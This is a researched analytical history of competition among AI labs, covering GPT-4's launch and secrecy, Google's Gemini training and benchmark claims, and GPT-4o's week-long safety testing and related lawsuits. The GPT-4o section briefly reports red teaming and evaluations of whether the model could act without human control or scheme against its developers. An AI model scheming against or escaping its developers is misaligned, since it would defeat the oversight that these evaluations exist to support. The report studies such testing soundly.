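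None of these figures measures how long OpenAI delayed a model that was otherwise ready. During those months its staff also used human ratings to make GPT-4 more helpful, which any version for customers would have needed. OpenAI probably meant pre-training when it wrote that the model had "finished training" in August. It tested the launch version internally on 10 March, four days before release, but had already tested several similar versions.

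To understand acceleration risk better, OpenAI recruited forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changing the date of the GPT-4 launch, its publicity or the way OpenAI would sell access would affect concrete signs of acceleration. The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying the launch by a further six months and publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3.

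OpenAI did not publish the number of forecasters, the signs they considered or the size of the effects they predicted. Readers therefore can't tell whether the forecasters expected a six-month delay to slow the field by a few days or by many months. OpenAI also reported no specific finding about commercial terms, and it called the method experimental.

A separate evaluation found that GPT-4's most likely international effect would be to increase demand for competitors' products in other countries. It also listed conditions that could speed up a race, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states and knowledge shared between scientists. OpenAI controls few of these conditions, though it did decide when to launch GPT-4.

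OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March without waiting the further six months. It didn't keep the publicity quiet either. The launch included a live video demonstration and a list of well-known companies already using the model. ChatGPT subscribers could use GPT-4 at once, and developers could join a waiting list. OpenAI partly explained the publicity by saying that recent launches had taught it that a quiet approach may achieve little when a product gives people new abilities they can easily use. This presumably refers to ChatGPT, which became famous after a very plain announcement. OpenAI gave no reason for rejecting the delay.

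One possible reason is that a delay would have achieved less by March. Google and Microsoft had already committed themselves to chatbots. Anthropic released Claude on the same day as GPT-4, and Google announced that it would open PaLM to developers. Holding GPT-4 until September would not have undone ChatGPT's effect on these companies. On the other hand, GPT-4 was far better than the models its competitors had shown, so releasing it gave them a new standard to reach. The forecasters presumably considered such effects, but without their reasoning or numbers, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the company was right to go ahead.

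OpenAI described the launch as a balance between limiting risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment. That could be an honest judgement that the benefits outweighed some acceleration, but one would also expect it from a company that did not want to lose its lead. The system card doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that OpenAI had considered the effect on the race and had a prediction that waiting would help.

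OpenAI was more open than most companies would have been in publishing the prediction, but doing so committed it to nothing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "costly signals" for statements or actions whose sender would be harmed by backing down or breaking a promise. A public pledge to hold GPT-4 until it had passed certain tests would have been a costly signal, because outsiders could have seen OpenAI break it.

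### Keeping GPT-4's details secret

OpenAI had published the figures needed to calculate GPT-3's training compute. For GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, and nearly everything about the data. It gave two reasons, the "competitive landscape" and safety, but did not say how much each mattered. The two overlap, because information that helps competitors train a similar model also helps careless developers do so.

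Without these figures, a company that wants to match GPT-4 has to guess how large a training run to plan, and guesses could vary widely. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) infers a size for GPT-4 from a chart of its scaling. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, a model that large would have needed about 28 trillion tokens, some 60 times as much text as was available for GPT-3. The paper finds a design in which each token passes through only part of the model more realistic, and on that basis estimates about 2 trillion tokens and an underlying model of around 1.1 trillion parameters.

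The two token counts differ by a factor of 14, so training compute would differ by the same factor for any given number of active parameters. A rival that guessed too high would order far more chips than it needed, while one that guessed too low might spend months on a model that couldn't compete. Secrecy could therefore slow competitors by causing such mistakes, or lead them to buy extra capacity to be safe.

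OpenAI published GPT-4's exam results, including a score around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom tenth. It also reported that it had predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most one thousandth of the compute. Competitors could conclude that larger models were still improving predictably, even if they couldn't copy GPT-4.

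Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), part of its May 2024 transparency index, gives GPT-4 zero for disclosure of its data size, compute, energy use and development time. The model earned points in a few other areas, such as for describing how OpenAI filtered harmful data. Without the missing figures, researchers outside OpenAI can't work out how much of GPT-4's improvement came from a larger training run and how much from better methods. A regulator that wanted to limit training compute would also have to take OpenAI's word for how much GPT-4 used.

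OpenAI let more than 50 outside experts examine versions of GPT-4, and it promised to share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on how much to publish. But the Alignment Research Center called its own testing of these models "insufficient for many reasons", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*. Testing a model's behaviour also can't replace information about how the developer made it.

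Google became more guarded too. In May 2023 it withheld the size of PaLM 2, although it had published the first PaLM's size a year earlier. A Washington Post article from that spring, *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, quotes Brian Kihoon Lee, a researcher whom Google had laid off in January. He had written that publishing helps the whole field grow, but that in "wartime" a company must also watch how fast its competitors' share is growing. Lee was no longer at Google when it made the new policy, so his view is informed opinion, though it fits the change in what Google published. A newcomer in 2023 could expect less of the kind of help that OpenAI had got from Google's Transformer paper.

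### Did ChatGPT start the race?

OpenAI argued that releasing models gradually is safer than keeping them secret until they are very powerful, because developers learn how people misuse a model while it is still fairly weak, and society has time to adapt. GPT-4 is some evidence that developers do learn from earlier releases, since OpenAI used data from ChatGPT and other earlier models to reduce false statements. On OpenAI's internal tests, the launch version scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding invented facts about the world, and 29 points higher at keeping to a text the user supplied. It was also 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content.

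OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the results don't show how much of the improvement came from what it learned from users and how much from using a larger model. It might have learned many of the same lessons from a smaller trial. A release also affects competitors. If it makes them hurry, the next models arrive sooner and society has less of the time to adapt that gradual release was supposed to provide.

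Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, described the result as "toxic competition" and "a race to the bottom". The article that quotes her adds that ChatGPT probably pushed others to release their models, and that Bard opened in the same month as GPT-4. The shared month is weak evidence of that influence, but Google's memo and slides are much stronger evidence because they show managers moving staff and speeding up reviews within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

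But the race was already partly under way when ChatGPT launched. OpenAI's founders had been trying to catch Google since 2015. LaMDA, PaLM and Claude all existed before November 2022, and if Reuters is right, OpenAI was reacting to Anthropic. Even without the rush, OpenAI might have launched an assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, and several companies would probably have released chatbots to the public that year. ChatGPT's popularity showed how many people wanted a chatbot, which seems to have made Google's caution a threat to the business it was meant to protect.

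ChatGPT's popularity surprised OpenAI's staff. In interviews quoted by Willison, the researcher Jan Leike said in early 2023 that they were trying to catch up, and Schulman said he had expected a following but nothing on this scale. OpenAI can therefore hardly have meant to provoke Google on such a scale. Its surprise is also a reason to be careful with the GPT-4 forecast, since predicting how competitors will respond to a launch depends partly on predicting how popular it will be.

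During these months the rivalry changed release dates, publicity and review procedures, but there is no sign that it had yet produced a larger model. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT, and Google first ran Bard on a smaller version of LaMDA, which needed less computing power and could serve more users. Google's larger response came after April 2023, when it merged Google Brain and DeepMind.

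## How Google built Gemini, 2023 to 2024

On 20 April 2023 Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis. The new laboratory's most urgent task was to build Gemini, Google's answer to GPT-4. Google had announced Bard within weeks of its code red, but Gemini took most of a year because Google had to move chips and researchers from many projects to one large training run.

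### Two laboratories, one supply of chips

Both laboratories had trained large language models, Brain with PaLM and DeepMind with Gopher and Chinchilla. DeepMind also had Flamingo, which could answer questions about pictures, and Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. The two laboratories had become rivals, as The Next Web noted when they merged. Ynetnews' *AI wars* describes years of hostility, mostly over ethical oversight.

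The two laboratories also depended on the same chips, called TPUs (tensor processing units), which Google designs and uses to train and run its models. In March 2023, Victor and Efrati's *Alphabet’s Google and DeepMind Pause Grudges, Join Forces to Chase OpenAI*, published by the technology news site The Information, reported on the joint project. According to a summary in The Decoder's *Gemini*, each laboratory had wanted to build its own competitor to GPT-4. A person familiar with the situation said that the computing power this required left them "little choice but to work together". Employees at both laboratories felt that OpenAI had outflanked them, and it had also hired away some of their important researchers.

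The source is anonymous, but some arithmetic supports the claim about computing power. AI Impacts, a research group, gives PaLM's training compute as 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP. The PaLM paper, which Lennart Heim quotes, describes a run on 6,144 TPUs for 50 days and then on 3,072 for another 14, which makes 8.4 million chip-hours. By Epoch AI's estimate Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 20 times as much. At the same rate of work per chip, that comes to

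8.4 million × (5 × 10^25 / 2.56 × 10^24) ≈ 164 million chip-hours

A training run of this size would have taken about three years on the 6,144 chips used for PaLM, and runs stop being worth extending after roughly nine months. To finish in four months, Google would have needed around 57,000 of the same chips. Two laboratories each doing such a run would have needed twice as many in total.

Pichai and Hassabis publicly explained the merger in *Google DeepMind*. Pichai wrote that one team backed by Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Jeff Dean became chief scientist, and his first project was to be a series of powerful models that handle several kinds of data. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, a separate message to DeepMind's staff, Hassabis (2023) asked for greater speed and simpler decisions. He added that he, Pichai, Dean and James Manyika had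 already been coordinating "over recent months". The merger therefore made permanent a cooperation that had probably begun soon after ChatGPT's launch.

Neither man mentioned OpenAI. Both promised that the new unit would develop AI safely and responsibly but didn't explain how a merger would help. Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, called the merger Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. Dean was more specific about chips a year later. He told Fortune (2024) that the merger let Google "pool the compute so that we focus on training one large-scale effort".

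Before the merger, DeepMind had spent years on problems such as predicting the shapes of proteins, work that later won a Nobel prize but contributed little to Google's profits. After the merger, according to Fortune (2025), it concentrated almost entirely on general models that could keep pace with OpenAI, Microsoft and others. Google Research, under Manyika, kept subjects such as quantum computing, health and climate. A year later, in *Building for our AI future*, Pichai announced a further consolidation and gave "smarter compute allocation" as one benefit of combining Google's AI infrastructure teams, which suggests that the first merger had not settled how to divide chips between teams.

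### How Google trained Ultra

*Gemini* (2023), the technical report by Google's Gemini Team, describes how the company trained its first Gemini models. They came in three sizes: Nano, which runs on phones; Pro, which balances quality against cost; and Ultra, the largest. Google trained the models on two kinds of TPU, v4 and v5e, and used v4 for Ultra. It had introduced v4 in 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

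Google groups v4 chips into pods of 4,096. Each pod has 64 cubes of 64 chips each, and an optical switch can change the connections between cubes in about ten seconds. Google kept a few cubes in each pod in reserve to replace others that broke down or needed maintenance.

One pod was too small for Ultra, so Google combined pods in several data centres. Within each pod, engineers divided the model among the chips. They split the data among the pods, which combined their results over Google's own network before each new step. Every pod had to wait for the slowest one, but Google found its network fast enough for this arrangement.

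Training across several sites also lets a company respond to a rival faster. A new data centre usually takes years to build, but a company that can link existing ones only has to take their chips away from other work. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the chips for Gemini Ultra needed about 35 megawatts, more than for any earlier model in its data. Google could draw this power from data centres it already had.

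With so many chips, failures are frequent. If each chip fails once every ten years on average, 6,144 chips will have a failure about every 14 hours, and 57,000 about every hour and a half. Developers usually save the model's state to storage at intervals and reload it after a failure, which wastes the work done since the last save and the time spent reloading. Google instead kept extra copies of the state in its machines' memory and recovered from an undamaged copy. The share of time that its largest training job spent on useful new work rose from 85 to 97 percent. For a run of Ultra's estimated size, the difference is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the computation used to train PaLM.

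A damaged chip can return a wrong number without producing an error message, and the error can then spread through the model. Google expected such faults to affect training every week or two. It had built its system so that repeating a calculation gave exactly the same result, which allowed engineers to find the faulty machine by rerunning a suspicious step. It also tested idle machines for such faults.

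Google trained Gemini on text, images, audio and video together from the start, whereas developers had often attached a separate image system to an already trained language model. Gemini could take in mixed text and images as one sequence, with video as a series of still frames and sound as features from a Google speech model. It could also produce images. The Gemini Team credited DeepMind's Flamingo and Google's CoCa and PaLI with inspiring how it handled images. The team used the method of Hoffmann and colleagues to set the amount of training data for the largest models. It trained the smaller ones on much more data than that method called for, since extra training improves a small model without making it more expensive to run.

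Google published the sizes of the two Nano models but not of Pro or Ultra. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 5 × 10^25 FLOP would train a model with about 650 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens, if every token passed through the whole model. This is only a rough guide, because the best ratio may differ when much of the data is images and audio.

### How much larger than GPT-4?

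Epoch AI puts Ultra's training compute at 2.4 times GPT-4's. The table compares its estimates for several models, with PaLM's published figure added.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.56 × 10^24 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google, 2023) | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google, 2024) | 1.6 × 10^25 | 0.8 |
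| Grok-3 (xAI, 2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 22 |

The figures for GPT-4 and the Gemini models are rough. OpenAI and Google disclosed neither the number of chips nor the length of the training runs, so Epoch AI worked out GPT-4's compute from second-hand reports of both. For Gemini Ultra, it combined what was known about the hardware with an estimate from the model's test scores. To estimate compute from scores, researchers fit a curve to the scores of models whose compute is known, then read off the compute that corresponds to the new model's score. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

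That error is nearly as large as the gap between Ultra and GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, gives GPT-4 as an example of its least certain category, in which the true value may be 31 times higher or lower. The extremes seem implausible, since the lowest would make GPT-4's training run barely twice the size of GPT-3's. But it is quite possible that the Ultra and GPT-4 runs were about equal, or that Ultra's was five times larger. *Google DeepMind Gemini*, on the website LifeArchitect, estimates that Ultra has 1.5 trillion parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, these figures imply 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than five times Epoch AI's figure for Ultra.

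Estimates differ on which run cost more. Cottier and colleagues added the price of electricity to the share of the chips' value that each run used up, and estimated $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Ultra. The Stanford AI Index for 2024 based its estimates on the price of renting the same chips, and put GPT-4 at $78 million and Ultra at $191 million, according to Voronoi's *Google’s Gemini Ultra Cost $191M to Develop*. Google doesn't pay the rental price for its own TPUs. Cottier and colleagues assumed that each TPU costs Google about $5,000, but that is also a guess, and they think the total for a model trained on TPUs could be five times higher or lower. If they are roughly right, Google could train a larger model than OpenAI for less money, which would have made scale an attractive way to compete.

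Google also committed more people than OpenAI. The Gemini report lists 941 contributors, compared with 284 in OpenAI's GPT-4 report. This exaggerates the difference, because 428 of Google's contributors had minor roles that may have taken only about 1 percent of their working time. Even so, Cottier and colleagues estimate that staff, including their equity, made up 49 percent of the cost of developing Gemini Ultra, the highest share among the four models they examined.

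Some observers had expected a much bigger run. In August 2023, *Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) predicted that Google would reach five times GPT-4's pre-training compute by the end of the year, with a clear path to 20 times by the end of 2024. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, these figures are about 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

Ultra reached about half the first figure, which is within the usual error of the estimate, so the forecast for 2023 was probably too high but may have been right. The forecast for 2024 was less accurate, since the first model Epoch AI believes used more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI has no figure for some of Google's later models, such as Gemini 2.0 Pro, and one of them could have been larger than it appears. Patel and Nishball based their forecast on the chips Google was installing, and they may have been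 right about those, but a company with 20 times the capacity doesn't have to use it all for one training run. It also needs chips for experiments and for answering users.

### From announcement to release

Pichai announced Gemini at Google's developer conference on 10 May 2023, while the model was still in training. Announcing a product that early gives customers a reason not to commit to a competitor, although Google may equally have wanted to reassure investors after Bard's poor start. That autumn a press report, *Google Delays Release of Gemini AI That Aims to Compete With OpenAI*, described a team under pressure. Sergey Brin was spending four to five days a week with the developers, and an unnamed person was unsure whether Gemini had met Google's standard. Google was also getting less user feedback than OpenAI, whose customers used its GPT models every day.

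On 6 December Google presented all three sizes but released only the smaller two. It put Pro into Bard and held Ultra back, saying it still had to finish safety checks, including external tests, and further post-training. Ultra reached the public on 8 February 2024, nine weeks later and almost eleven months after GPT-4.

Google could therefore claim in December that it had overtaken OpenAI before anyone outside the company could check. A company that trails a rival has a strong reason to publish good results early, but doing so does less harm than releasing the model early. Google's explanation for the nine-week gap is believable, since post-training and testing usually take that long. But it published no schedule, so outsiders can't tell whether it planned the gap or wanted to release Ultra in December and found that it wasn't ready.

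With the announcement, Google released a video that seemed to show a person drawing and playing games in front of a camera while Gemini watched and replied almost instantly. Google had given the model still images and written instructions, then shortened the answers and removed the delays. It disclosed the last two changes beneath the video but explained the rest only when journalists asked. *A Story of Fall and Rise*, an online history of AI, calls the video a "fake demo", which is slightly unfair because the model had produced the answers. Viewers would still have believed that Gemini could do something it could not. Like Bard's telescope mistake, the video suggests that Google was anxious to impress, but it is not good evidence of how carefully Google tested the model.

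The other dispute was about the claim that Ultra was better than GPT-4. Google's most prominent result was a score of 90.0 percent on MMLU, just above the 89.8 percent that the test's creators give for human experts. Google compared this with the previous best, GPT-4's 86.4 percent, but the two companies had tested their models differently. OpenAI had shown GPT-4 five example questions and taken its answer. Google had Ultra work through each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning, and accepted the most common answer if enough attempts agreed. Otherwise Google used a single answer given without written reasoning.

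Google did publish both scores for both models further on in the same report. The table also includes some of its other comparisons.

| Test | How the model answered | Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | After five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| MMLU | 32 reasoned attempts | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| MATH (competition problems) | After four examples | 53.2% | 52.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | No examples | 74.4% | 67.0% |
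| HellaSwag (common sense) | After ten examples | 87.8% | 95.3% |
| MMMU (questions about images) | One attempt | 59.4% | 56.8% |

Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 each scored higher on one of the two versions of the MMLU test. Using 32 attempts raised Ultra's score by six points and GPT-4's by less than one. That could mean Ultra was better at reasoning when the method allowed for it, but Google chose the method after finding that it gave Ultra its highest score. The simpler test is the fairer guide for chatbot users, who normally get one answer.

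Small differences in the other rows don't mean much either. The Gemini Team found that a hundred additional training steps on web pages related to the HellaSwag test raised Ultra's score to 96.0 percent when it was given one example, compared with 92.3 percent for GPT-4. They warned that results on it depend heavily on what is in the training data, and asked for better tests.

Overall, Ultra was about as good as GPT-4 with text and somewhat better with images. It used 2.4 times as much training compute as GPT-4, and a scaling law would predict roughly this small an improvement. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, that increase in compute lowers the loss by only about 4 percent. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 more than a year before Google announced Ultra, so by the time Google caught up in early 2024, OpenAI had already had time to improve on GPT-4.

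### Gemini 1.5 and Sora on the same day

On 15 February 2024, one week after Ultra's release, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once, was up to a million tokens, about 30 times that of the first Gemini models. A few hours later OpenAI announced Sora, which made videos up to a minute long from a written description. Sora got most of the attention, and many people concluded that OpenAI had timed its announcement to overshadow Google's.

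A match to the day is more striking than two launches in the same week. Two companies with six unrelated launches a year each should share a date about once every ten years:

6 × 6 / 365 ≈ 0.1 a year

If two companies each make twelve launches a year, they will launch on the same day by chance once every two and a half years on average. But companies don't spread launches evenly across the week. Many prefer Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays to get press coverage. If both companies do, they choose from about 156 days a year. The expected number of shared dates then rises to 0.23 a year with six launches each and 0.92, or about one a year, with twelve.

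There is still some reason to suspect that OpenAI timed its announcement around Google's. It was showing videos and giving access only to testers and a few artists, so it had no product launch to coordinate and could have published on almost any day. But OpenAI might also have fixed the date weeks before, and no internal message that would settle the question has become public.

Neither company could have built its model in response to the other's, because both models must have been months in the making. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that Sora took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) notes that Google trained Gemini 1.5 Pro, like Ultra, on pods of v4 chips across several data centres. Patel and Nishball had written in August 2023 that the next version of Gemini was already in training, and this may have been 1.5 Pro. Rivalry could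 have changed at most the date of the 15 February announcements, and perhaps which of Sora's videos OpenAI chose to show.

Google had just begun selling access to Ultra when it announced a successor that Epoch AI estimates took about a third as much compute to train. This was probably because two teams were working to separate schedules and the slower one finished only a week before the faster one. The timing would be odd if Google was mainly trying to win publicity.

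### Was Gemini a reaction to OpenAI?

Google had much of what it needed for Gemini before ChatGPT appeared. It had TPU v4 chips, the software that ran PaLM across thousands of them, DeepMind's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, and several models that could interpret images. Even without ChatGPT, it would almost certainly have trained a larger model than PaLM next.

Google's training compute also grew at an ordinary rate. It grew by about six times a year between PaLM and Gemini Ultra, compared with about 4.4 times a year for OpenAI between GPT-3 and GPT-4, counting from one publication to the next. If Epoch AI's estimate for Ultra is too high by its usual margin of error, Google's rate falls to 3.7 times a year. Google may have sped up to catch OpenAI, but the figures fit just as well with both companies following the same scaling curve.

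OpenAI's influence is much clearer in how Google organised the work. Google had owned DeepMind for nine years and let it run as a nearly separate laboratory, despite duplicated effort and quarrels. Within five months of ChatGPT's launch, it merged DeepMind with Google Brain. According to press accounts from the time, the two labs began to cooperate because each wanted to match GPT-4 and there were not enough chips for both to try. Dean's later explanation fits this. The two memos are weaker evidence because they were public announcements, but their emphasis on speed also fits.

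If Brain and DeepMind had stayed separate and split the same computing power equally, each could have trained a model with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 used. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, that model's loss would have been about 3.5 percent higher than Gemini Ultra's. On these assumptions, the merger doubled the computing power used in the largest training run but made the model only modestly better. Google may have gained more from having its best engineers solve the problem of hardware failures once instead of twice.

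The estimate assumes that Google would have given the two laboratories the same total without pressure from OpenAI, but it might well have given them less. Google might also have merged them eventually because of cost, since each new generation of models needed many times more computing power than the last. Brain's and DeepMind's plans from before the merger would show how far OpenAI changed the decision. If either laboratory had already intended a training run close to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, competition mostly changed who trained the model and how soon.

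## Safety testing under launch deadlines: GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, I/O, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound together. Google had released Gemini Ultra three months earlier. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without the model card it had promised for such releases. Each company had to decide how long to test a nearly finished model and when to publish the results.

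### One week of tests for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the first big test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a recently adopted policy for evaluating models for catastrophic risks. The framework covered cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, persuasion, and the model's ability to act without human control. OpenAI rated each risk low, medium, high or critical, and could release a model only if every rating was medium or low after safeguards.

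The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that some of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders, according to three people who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI had sent out invitations to a launch party before the tests began, and the testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees.

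A representative of the preparedness team, also unnamed, confirmed that the tests were done in a week and agreed that the timing had been "squeezed", but said the team had enough time to complete them. His team had held dry runs in the weeks before and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that time would be short. In April he had agreed with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but recognised that the launch had been stressful. She said the company would allow more time in future.

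The two sides agree on most of the facts. The one-week figure is credible because someone defending the tests confirmed it. The party looks worse than it was, because the fallback plan let OpenAI launch some version of GPT-4o on the planned day whatever the test results. Many employees expected the model to pass anyway, but they were dismayed that OpenAI had treated its new policy as an afterthought the first time it mattered.

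OpenAI published its full account of GPT-4o's safety testing on 8 August 2024, 87 days after the launch. At launch it had said only that the model scored no higher than medium in any risk category. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rated the model borderline medium for persuasion and low in every other category. In the persuasion test, GPT-4o's text was no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons. The model solved 19 percent of high-school-level hacking puzzles and almost none of the harder ones.

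The card also shows that the week was only part of the testing. More than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, worked on successive versions from early March until late June, starting about ten weeks before the launch and continuing for six weeks after it. OpenAI tested for catastrophic risks throughout development, with a "final sweep" before launch, which is probably the week that the Post described. OpenAI wrote the card after the Post's article and had a reason to stress the longer effort, but the dates are specific enough to take seriously.

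The independent groups METR and Apollo Research tested GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released its text version. METR gave the model 86 long tasks in areas such as programming and cybersecurity, and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo Research thought it unlikely that GPT-4o could scheme against its developers with catastrophic results. These findings support the low ratings, but they came too late to affect the release. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *GPT-4o System Card*, greeted the publication with "At last" but noted that the outside tests came after deployment.

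OpenAI did postpone the voice feature, the highlight of its May demonstration, to the autumn for more safety testing, as The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* notes. This was less dangerous than releasing the feature untested, but OpenAI had still gained publicity in May for something most users could not yet have, much as Google had done with Gemini Ultra the previous December.

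### What a short test can miss

A week can be enough for automated tests, because computers can hold thousands of conversations with a model in a day. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in every 1,000 conversations of a certain kind. The chance that *n* independent tests all miss the problem is

(1 − 0.001)^*n*

which is 37 percent after 1,000 tests and 5 percent after 3,000. A developer with enough chips could run 3,000 tests in an afternoon, but only if it already knew which kind of conversation to try.

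Finding that out takes people and time. Experts have to explore the model, notice something odd and work out how to reproduce it, and then researchers have to train the model differently and test it again. Some studies have a minimum length. To learn whether GPT-4o's voice could have a lasting effect on political opinions, OpenAI questioned participants again a week after they had listened or talked to it, so no one could plan, run and analyse such a study in seven days.

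In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* describes the company as racing to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, and quotes an unnamed tester who called its approach "reckless" and thought it should be getting more cautious. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

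The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the change, because OpenAI did not spend all of those six months on testing. Testers may also have become faster by reusing methods from earlier models. OpenAI made neither argument when the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report. A spokesperson did not say how many days testers were getting, and instead referred the newsletter to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had just revised to let it relax some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without them.

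The design of a test can matter more than its duration. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, published in August 2025, included new scores for GPT-4o. The older model handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100 percent of the time on single questions, but only 73.5 percent of the time in conversations with several exchanges. The second set of questions may also have been harder, so the length of the conversation may not explain the whole difference. Still, testers could have asked single questions for six months without discovering the weakness, and more time would have helped only if they had used it to try longer conversations.

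Developers often test an earlier version of a model so that testing can start before training ends. This is adequate when later changes are small or can only make the model safer. An early version that has not yet learned to refuse requests can even be better for measuring dangerous knowledge, because refusals don't hide what it knows. For its biology tests, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o to answer risky questions directly.

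An early version is a poor guide to the final model when later training adds abilities or changes how the model treats users. An early GPT-4o refused to identify people by their voices in 83 percent of the cases where it should have, and the released version did so in 98 percent. That safeguard improved, but training can also weaken one by accident. A sensible compromise is to test an early version at length and then repeat the most important tests on the final one. OpenAI seems to have done roughly this with GPT-4o. Its fallback plan was safer in one respect, because the company would have released exactly the version it had tested.

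### Did Google's conference set the date?

The Post's sources blamed OpenAI's leaders for the deadline and did not mention Google's conference, but others did. The morning after the launch, Palazzolo and Huang wrote in *OpenAI’s Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA ‘Her’* that OpenAI might have stolen "some thunder" from Google. That October, Fortune (2024) described the demonstration as timed to steal Google's thunder, but gave no source. It did cite people familiar with OpenAI's inner workings when it reported that relentless pressure to launch products was straining the research and safety teams.

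The most detailed claim comes from lawsuits. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their law firm Edelson PC, alleges that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May. It alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in the year, but that Altman moved the launch to 13 May and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time.

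Kristie Carrier sued in June 2026 over the death of her 24-year-old daughter Alice, another ChatGPT user. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* in that case repeats the claim about Google and adds that Altman wanted to "steal the spotlight". The table compares the main allegations in the two complaints with the evidence they cite.

| Allegation | Evidence cited |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-4o later in 2024 | None |
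| Altman moved the launch because of Google's date | None |
| OpenAI compressed months of testing into one week | Press reports, which support the week; the Post gave no planned length |
| Altman overruled staff who asked for more time | None |
| OpenAI planned the party before it knew the test results | An employee's words, which match those in the Post |

The lawyers may have sources they haven't disclosed, but for now the claims about Google and about Altman's personal role rest on their word alone. The Carrier complaint also overstates some of its evidence, applying the "reckless" remark from the Financial Times to the testing of GPT-4o, although City AM attributes the remark to someone who was working as a tester almost a year after the launch.

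Other families have made the same allegations, for example in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). These complaints add little evidence, because several of the lawsuits share lawyers and quote the same employee. The Carrier lawyers also cite testimony from Musk v. Altman. Helen Toner, a former director, testified that Altman had launched GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model, without a review by OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board. Murati testified that Altman had lied to her about a model's safety review. Their testimony is about how Altman treated internal reviews and doesn't show why he chose 13 May.

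OpenAI and Altman answered the Raine lawsuit in November 2025 with a general denial and asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*. They argued that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that OpenAI also blamed misuse of the product and said GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before its release. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that the company was ignoring evidence that it had rushed the model to market without full testing.

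A general denial rejects every allegation, including the one about Google, but does not explain how OpenAI chose the date. In December 2025 the two sides were still deciding which chat transcripts to make public, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). As of early October 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the claims about the launch. Edelson told Fortune (2025) that a trial would examine whether OpenAI had rushed a dangerous product to win the AI race. A trial might also reveal the launch schedules from early 2024, which would show whether and when the date moved.

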